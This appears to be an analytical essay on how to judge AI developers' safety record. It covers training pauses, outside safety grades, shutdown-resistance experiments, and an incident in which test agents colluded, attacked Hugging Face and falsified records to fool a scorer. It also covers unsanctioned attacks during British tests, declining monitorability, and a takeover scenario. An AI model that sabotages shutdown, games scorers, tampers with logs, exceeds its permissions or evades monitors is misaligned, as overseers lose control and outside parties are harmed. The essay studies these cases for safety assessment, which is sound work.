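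OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within two months. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Bilge reports that OpenAI used the time to improve security after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The pauses covered training, which OpenAI's November 2025 statement on aligning and controlling superintelligence had left out.

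The August pause also came closest to testing OpenAI's rule about the Critical threshold. OpenAI had said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in hacking. On 1 September it confirmed the classification, and two days later it began releasing the model with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. The release fits the rule if the safeguards were adequate, which OpenAI itself judged.

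The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's account, traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. But the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the pause lasted at most about eight weeks for that model.

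OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. This is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's promise of control, because the company gave up revenue over a control problem. The loss was limited because the next version came out in November.

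Much less is known about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. He had a reason to mention it, since it supported his case that companies can be left to hold back their own models. The delay deserves little weight because its length, its cost and the nature of the fault are unknown.

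Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay removes about half the lead.

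Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and that more than a hundred others are following. Smaller-scale research continues, so the delay has not set all of Anthropic's work back six weeks. The National reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its safety or security work in January.

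Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company alone will decide when it is ready. But the post contains the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing of 26 October, before its shares began trading, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the author accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

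It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, ten days before its stock market debut. WPXI reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay. That rise does not show that the delay was harmless, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, as Tech Trenches notes. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is a better example of a sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

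| Action | Trigger | Length | Known cost | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and a model that might have reached the Critical level | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | No figure | OpenAI's account only |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | An agent that got past a network filter, or earlier probing of government sites | At most about eight weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra | A competitive disadvantage, by OpenAI's account | The date of the next release |
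| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions | For good; a successor came out in November | The October launch | That the model did not come out, but not the test results |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | Very little |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | No incident; better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Part of a small lead, and the time of reassigned staff | The October filing, but not the start dates |

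Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its choices in ways that are hard to see. The same caution applies to OpenAI, because a company whose agents have just broken into another firm has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it, though OpenAI probably gave up more in September.

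### What outside graders found

The latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, is a broader outside check. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal and Robert Trager of Oxford, to grade nine companies. The institute collected evidence until 3 June from published documents, news reports and a survey of the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six subjects. Each expert graded the subjects they knew best against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. The index did not cover SSI or Microsoft.

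"Existential safety", the subject closest to controlling superhuman systems, had the lowest grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received D+, Google DeepMind D, and the other six, including Meta, xAI and Alibaba's cloud business, F. The grade covers a company's plans as well as its monitoring of models it uses internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, which scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

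Four companies, however, said in the survey that they had a plan to keep the AGI they were building controllable, safe and beneficial. OpenAI and Meta said they had published theirs, while Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had one internally. OpenAI linked to a page of principles, such as using several layers of defence, and Meta linked to its safety framework. Z.ai said it had not published its plan because the field was changing quickly and much remained uncertain.

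Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a plan. The institute wanted detailed proposals that were highly likely to solve the problem of control, with clear criteria for halting development. It found no public plan from Anthropic or OpenAI that gave a numerical estimate of the chance of control failing. A document can usefully guide a company's work and still fall far short of the institute's standard. But the companies say the stakes may include human survival, so the institute is right to ask for more than principles.

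Another survey question, closer to the case of the model that ignored a stop instruction, covered the emergency measures each company had in place. Z.ai ticked every box, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours and a live drill in the past year. OpenAI said it could quickly withdraw a model or restrict its functions, and had done so in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI's answer is stronger evidence than Z.ai's because users could see the old version come back. The rollback shows that the company can withdraw a product that behaves badly, but not that it could stop an agent trying to avoid shutdown.

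The index has limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A different panel might have been more generous. The French developer Mistral, which came last overall, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own controls. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

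Its evidence predates the summer's incidents and every pause in the table. By early June, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of slowing or pausing development if other companies did the same, but no company had committed to go first. OpenAI and Anthropic have since stopped some work unilaterally, which goes further than the promises the panel graded. The two companies may deserve a higher mark for these pauses in the next edition, but the attack on Hugging Face will count against OpenAI.

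### Misreading the record

The most common mistake is to give a company credit when it announces something. An assessor who made this mistake in July 2023 would have recorded that a fifth of OpenAI's computing power was going to the control of superintelligence. It would have been more accurate to record the pledge as pending and set a date for checking it. Anthropic's six-week delay is also partly pending, because the company has not yet shown what it did with the time.

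The assessor also has to identify the developer's action correctly. The National opens its article by saying that Anthropic is postponing the release of its next model, but later correctly describes a delay in training. A delay in training might not delay the release by as much, because pretraining comes long before release and Anthropic could make up some of the time.

Anthropic's new waiting period shows that an announcement can sound stronger than the action it describes. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to examine the model before it helps to build the next one. In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic can fairly reply that a company loses ground to its rivals if it waits alone, but not if a law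 makes them wait too. Even so, the voluntary wait is an experiment, and it is much shorter than the one Amodei thinks the industry needs.

A pause is evidence that somebody noticed a problem and could stop the work, though it is also easy to misread as proof of danger. OpenAI's pauses followed real failures, and the assessor should grade those failures, not the pauses. If a pause counted against a company, the company would have a reason to keep working, or to stop without telling anyone.

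The absence of a pause also does not mean that a company's models behave better. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused more often than the other developers, but their models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used only 25 scenarios, and it measured a narrower fault than the one that sank GPT-6.1 Astra. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so the tracker is less independent of OpenAI than of the other developers.

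Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI is allowing some version of this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force, which deals with superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to a company's computing cluster logs could confirm when a training run stopped and restarted, and how much computing power went to safety research.

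## Reading today's failures of control

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and in the following weeks other testers reported that models had attacked real targets during exercises. None of these models was superintelligent by the usual definitions. What these failures mean for much stronger models depends on what caused them. If the cause was a badly built test, fixing the test removes the problem. But if the cause was the way developers train models, or having a goal at all, the problem will probably carry over to stronger models, which could do more damage.

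### Why a system might avoid being stopped

Theorists expected AI to resist shutdown long before anyone could test for it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from changing their goals. He called these tendencies drives and thought they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

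The argument does not require a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so staying on helps it do its job. The same is true of most other jobs. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

This gives a system a reason to resist shutdown, but that doesn't mean a particular model will. A model might never work out that shutdown threatens its task, or it might give more weight to an instruction to stop. Omohundro's "unless" also allows for a design that removes the reason.

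Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed one in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let her stop it. Its goal is to do what is good for her, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which. If the robot defers to her, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, which is worth 0. The options are then worth:

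act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring beats the next best option by 4, the expected loss that the human prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

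The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. At 99% confidence, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. At 100%, both are worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by deferring.

At that point, even rare human mistakes can make deferring the worse choice. If the human decides wrongly a fixed share *e* of the time, deferring in the first example is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting at once only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. With the robot that is 99% sure, she would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time. In both cases, deferring is better only if she makes fewer mistakes than the robot would make alone.

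This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control superintelligence this way. People may always know best what they want, but a superintelligent system would usually judge better whether a plan would achieve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. A far more capable AI could reach the same conclusion about adults.

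The result also depends on several other assumptions:

- The human knows something that the robot does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states this formally: the value of the action is known to the human, while the robot has only a set of probabilities.
- The human's decision is the robot's only source of that information. If it could find out some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.
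- The robot makes one decision, not a long series of them.
- The robot's goal really is the human's good.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet with present models because developers train them largely by rewarding high scores, which are only a proxy for what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A company that sells capable agents therefore has a commercial reason to make them decisive.

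### What shutdown tests have measured

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models resist shutdown. It gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems, sometimes even when Palisade had told it beforehand to comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged the shutdown less often.

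Palisade then made its instructions stricter, telling models in one prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the stricter instructions mostly reduced resistance but did not end it, and the resistance rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version:

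| What the model was told | Share of episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked every time with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, over 500 episodes each. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of being wiped and replaced should have brought it out. The team concluded that conflicting instructions were a simpler explanation.

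The two groups' percentages are easy to misread because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance, including trying to save work first. Gemini's 93% failure rate in the first version of Google DeepMind's test therefore reflects much milder behaviour than Grok 4's 93% in Palisade's.

Palisade's researchers considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions, but said these "can't be the whole explanation". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own test and found that they worked less well than the prompts it had written. This supports Google DeepMind's view that wording matters a great deal. It also means that only one of two specialist teams that tried to write a clear stop instruction fully succeeded.

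By a standard statistical rule, a perfect score over 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million such instructions. That limit applies only to the scenario the researchers tested, and they do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

One commenter on the post objected that the team had overlooked how a model that delays shutdown to finish its maths problems is following exactly the reasoning Omohundro described. In the commenter's view, a clear instruction only outweighs that reasoning for now, and developers can't write one in advance for every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the test shows this only when shutdown gets in the way of one assigned task, and gives no evidence of a general habit of self-preservation.

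They agree about what happened but disagree about what stronger models would do on longer tasks. The researcher is right that the test doesn't reveal a survival drive. But an operator who needs to stop an agent has much the same problem whether the agent is trying to survive or just trying to finish its task. Google DeepMind accepts that the behaviour is a real accident risk, because people can't be sure their instructions cover every situation.

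A 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously had a positive interaction. Gemini 3 Pro showed the most extreme behaviour overall.

A Google DeepMind team had found in related tests that sabotage almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that business users almost never write prompts that do. Song, one of the study's researchers, replied that her team's prompts had not stressed any goal. If she is right, the ambiguity objection is weaker here than against Palisade, because protecting another model does not help finish the assigned task. But the 99.7% figure comes from one model under one condition, so an assessor should not quote it as the rate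 at which AI resists shutdown.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Of the episodes where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once, 33% included reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle. The figure was 89% in the version with an advance warning. Some of the resistance may therefore have been an attempt to win a game. The same doubt applies to compliance, since a model that recognises a test could behave better in it than in actual use.

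### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is better evidence than a staged shutdown because OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke it. OpenAI was using the test, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, to measure its models' skills. It attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

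Those 1,200 were a small minority, and many had unknowingly received an impossible task. But of 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because they expected the results to be useful to everyone, and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

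The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on tasks they could not do. Many were already confident that there was no legitimate answer to find. Fortune (2026) had reported a slightly different motive in July, that the models were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

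The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

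Some of the agents' behaviour fits poorly with a simple drive for self-preservation. Agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs or make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. The agents protected their shared aim of passing. A safeguard designed only to detect a model trying to keep itself running would have missed much of this.

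The investigators' account has limits that affect how far anyone should generalise from it. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and say these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

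Those two omissions matter most for predicting what stronger models will do. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Until those investigations are done, the case shows that training produced agents willing to do this, but not how hard it would be to train that willingness out.

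The attack also revealed little new about capability. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for the research group Epoch AI, points out that experts' assessments and hacking benchmarks already implied that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The attack did reveal what the agents would do without permission and how long OpenAI would take to stop them.

### The British tests and other breaches

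The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident later that month. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises with seven models. It found that agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

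Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that rate is pooled across models. Mythos 5's own rate could be much higher, depending on how many of the runs it made. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to the two models, so the figure is also weak evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use.

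The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), states that the attempts failed and caused no known harm, and that nobody can be sure how far the model understood that its targets were real. That uncertainty matters less for judging control than for judging the model's motive, because an agent that can't tell a real company from a practice target is unsafe to run where it can reach real companies, even if its mistake is innocent.

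The institute contained the activity within about an hour of finding it. That is a good response time, but it excludes the time before discovery, and the tests had been running over four days. On the day the institute disclosed the incident, a second testing organisation reported more cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes both disclosures and reports that some attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded. Meta has also had a breach, which Aguirre raised in his criticism of Zuckerberg's essay. The problem is therefore not limited to OpenAI, though a shared style of testing may explain part of the similarity.

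### Faults of the model and faults of the test

In each of these cases, the model did something it should not have done even in a faulty test, although people can point to a fault in the test and say the model was merely responding to it.

| Case | Fault of the set-up | Fault of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown tests | Unclear whether finishing the task or shutting down came first | Delaying or sabotaging shutdown to finish |
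| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, poor isolation, reduced safeguards and missed warnings | Joining an attack that its own reasoning recognised as out of bounds, and falsifying records |
| British tests | Access to the live internet with the filters off | Acting against outside people and organisations without permission |

OpenAI bears much of the blame for the Hugging Face breach. According to its technical report, agents in the same system had already communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Better isolation would probably have prevented this particular attack.

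Imagining that OpenAI had built the test perfectly helps show which part of the evidence applies to stronger models. If every task had been solvable, fewer agents would have looked for a way to cheat. But real work includes impossible requests, such as a customer's demand for a program that can't exist, and nobody can remove those in advance. Perfect isolation would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it would not have changed their behaviour, and a more capable model might find a gap that its developers had missed.

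An assessor can still learn something about the developer from set-up faults. A company that can't isolate its current agents has given people little reason to trust it to isolate stronger ones. But a company can hire people and change its procedures. A fault in a model's training is harder to correct, because developers can't simply look up which part of the training caused it.

### When the record becomes harder to read

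Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, which the investigators could read in full. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising it, even while they were tampering with the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning, so the models had little reason to expect a scorer to read it.

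This is encouraging because it means that people could still find out what happened, but they found out afterwards. A readable record can't help stop an attack unless a person or program reads it in time. There was also too much for three people to read, and the AI tools they used to search for falsified entries missed some cases the three already knew about.

OpenAI has since reported that monitorability declined in GPT-6 Astra, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading its monitors. If the next large incident involves a model like that, investigators may learn less from the same number of transcripts. In experiments where weaker systems supervise stronger ones, oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap in capability widens.

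Safety researcher Paul Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. They would then have to depend on AI to check other AI. The Hugging Face agents' willingness to help one another and the Berkeley–Santa Cruz result are both reasons for caution about doing so. A monitor might not report what it sees if it treats the model it is watching as a peer, though neither case tested this directly.

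When AI systems become harder to monitor, a fall in detected failures also becomes hard to interpret, because people may just be catching fewer of them. Testers can check this by planting known failures and measuring how many the monitors find. If the monitors used to catch 90% of planted failures and now catch 45%, the same number of detected failures as before implies about twice as many real ones.

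### Warning of takeover, or cheating on a test

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the most alarming prominent interpretation of the Hugging Face attack. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, though he was speaking for himself. According to the transcript he published with Wiblin, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions people now make, and nobody could stop them.

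His argument starts with training, which rewards models for high scores. Some learn to cheat, and when developers penalise the cheating they catch, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. At Hugging Face, this led agents to mount a large, hidden effort to deceive a scorer. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that in less than a week the agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems and began giving themselves high marks.

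Christiano then asks what would happen if AI systems of 2028 had the same kind of fault. A much stronger system might treat people as the main threat to its score and try to reduce their ability to interfere. He describes how it could take control of a company, spread across the internet, recruit human allies and use each gain to make the next one easier. This is Omohundro's argument applied to a specific goal, getting a high score. The system would have a reason to resist human interference even if it didn't value its own survival, because interference would threaten its score.

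Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, says the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. He says the main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim for full control. METR's findings support the first of these, since the reasoning about tampering concerned the scorer. Much of the disagreement is over whether that is a minor or an enormous difference.

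Christiano compared the chance of AI takeover to a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but thinks it would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. El Diario de Sonora leaves out the condition, which makes the coin flip sound like his overall forecast. A separate figure of one in three, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is Patel's paraphrase. It is the chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, not the chance that it would do so.

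Christiano also says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports a particular number. His estimate is an expert's judgement, and the Hugging Face attack can't confirm it. In the lecture transcript he saw meaningful risk even within six to twelve months, while BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him the next evening as saying six to eighteen months. The half-year difference matters little in a forecast this uncertain.

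Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. The public affairs broadcaster TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. He was speaking generally, not analyzing Hugging Face. His view is also compatible with taking present failures seriously, since the few companies that control an AI can still lose control of it.

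The psychologist Gary Marcus gave a more specific sceptical reading in July, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He pointed out that OpenAI had switched off guardrails that might have prevented the attack. He thought that the system was following instructions and "just trying to cheat on a test", and had not developed a motive of its own. He still called the attack a wake-up call, expected more incidents like it and doubted that the guardrails would have been reliable.

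METR's report, which came out a month later, supports one part of this and weakens another. It found no ambition to take over the world, and the agents' overall aim did come from the test. But nobody had instructed them to organise hundreds of other agents, attack an outside company or falsify records. They developed those intermediate aims themselves, and the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that such aims will cause trouble.

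The disagreement is therefore about whether the same fault would lead stronger systems to pursue larger aims. Christiano thinks it could, because more capable systems can secure a reward in more ambitious ways. A sceptic can reply that the agents never showed any interest in controlling people, and that developers will have corrected the fault by the time a model could do so. Nothing measured in July settles this, because the agents could not have overpowered a government. Their failure to try is little evidence of what a system that could do so would choose.

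People may also get fewer warnings than they expect. MIRI gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If general AI passes through the human range that quickly, developers will have little time to study serious but still recoverable failures. One of the investigators at OpenAI expressed a similar worry in Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". But the pace of progress in Go is weak evidence about work that depends on laboratories, courts or other people, where learning is slower.

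Each new model tests whether developers can correct the fault, which makes this the easiest part of the dispute to check. The first results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permissions in the OpenAI test that GPT-5.6 Sol had often failed, as a sceptic would predict. But OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the same kind of fault. If developers remove a fault from one model and it returns in the next, they have learned to suppress it but do not yet understand its cause.

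## Weighing a failure when the developer aims at superintelligence

If a fault keeps coming back in new models, an assessor needs to know how strong those models will be. That is the best reason to let a developer's stated goal affect the grade of a failure, and it is easier to test as a calculation:

risk from an observed failure = P(C) × P(F given C) × L

P(C) is the probability that the developer reaches a target capability, C, within the period the assessor chose. P(F given C) is the probability that its system then has the same kind of failure because nobody has corrected it. L is the loss that would follow.

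The formula covers only future systems. The assessor separately grades what the failed model did and could have done, and the developer's plans do not affect that grade.

Take the model that ignored a stop instruction until its operator switched off the machine. Suppose the assessor looks five years ahead and chooses as C a system that can do a month of AI research without human help. The numbers here are all invented for illustration. P(C) is 0.20, P(F given C) is 0.05, and L is 1,000 on a scale where 1 is the loss from a serious AI incident today:

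0.20 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10

The 10 means little by itself, but it gives the assessor something to compare with when one of the numbers changes.

"Superintelligence" would be a poor choice for C. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a critic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that people cannot yet conceive of. The paper replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't help an assessor decide whether a developer has built superintelligence. Using a testable capability for C avoids most of this difficulty.

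The assessor also has to use the same C throughout. Taking P(C) from an easier target, such as AGI, and L from superintelligence would overstate the risk.

### Which number the goal can change

L depends on what the future system can do and where it runs, so a speech about superintelligence doesn't change it.

P(F given C) depends mostly on the failure. If a badly built test caused it, this probability hardly changes. If the cause was a training method that the developer will keep using, the probability could rise a lot, say from 0.01 to 0.05. The stated goal affects this probability only if it shows that the developer will use different methods, as Sutskever expects to do at SSI.

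The goal has its main effect on the remaining factor, P(C), and that effect is limited. A probability can't exceed 1, so if P(C) starts at 0.20, the developer's statements can multiply the risk by at most 5, and if it starts at 0.80, by at most 1.25. The goal therefore raises the risk by the smallest factor for the developers that everybody already expects to succeed, whose statements get the most attention.

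MIRI holds that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. If so, P(F given C) is high for every developer, whether or not its current models ignore instructions. One more failure then changes the estimate little, and preventing C takes priority over grading incidents more carefully. An assessor less certain than MIRI has more to learn from each failure.

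### Counting the same evidence twice

To decide how far a statement should raise P(C), the assessor compares how often it comes from developers that will reach C with how often it comes from those that won't. Suppose 60% of the first group and 20% of the second say they are building superintelligence. The statement is then three times as likely from a developer that will get there. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio, and multiply the odds by it:

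odds before the statement: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

odds after: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

new P(C): 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 0.43

On these numbers the statement more than doubles the risk, from 10 to about 21.

But a ratio of 3 is right only if the assessor has not yet counted anything that tends to accompany such statements. Most assessors will have arrived at 0.20 by looking at the developer's spending and milestones. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing often talk about superintelligence whether or not they will ever build it. Among those companies, suppose that 60% of the ones that will reach C make the statement, and so do 50% of the others. The remaining likelihood ratio is 1.2:

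odds after: 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30

new P(C): 0.30 ÷ 1.30 = 0.23

The risk now rises from 10 to about 11.5. An assessor who used 3 would count the spending twice, once directly and once through the statement that usually goes with it.

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have to avoid the same mistake. Their computer model of a power plant already allows for equipment being out of service for maintenance some of the time. If they study an event during which a pump really was out, they must not count the outage twice, as the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains.

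An assessor can also double count by treating repeated statements as separate evidence. If a chief executive announces the same goal in an essay, two interviews and a speech to investors, that is one piece of evidence, not four. A goal may also make success more likely by attracting money and researchers, but the assessor will already see that effect in the spending and hiring figures.

Some statements deserve more than 1.2. SSI has no product and has published almost nothing, so its statement duplicates little of the other evidence available to outsiders. A specific plan, such as Meta's intention to set aside computing power for AI to improve itself, also deserves more weight than a slogan because the spending total doesn't reveal it.

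### What the goal changes besides probability

A stated goal also affects which future systems the assessment covers. If a company makes only a shopping assistant, the assessor needs to consider the assistant's next few versions, but if it is building an automated AI researcher, the assessment has to include models that the company may use internally for months and never release. The assessor would ask whether those models share the training method behind the ignored stop instruction, and the company's goal is a good reason to ask even if they turn out not to.

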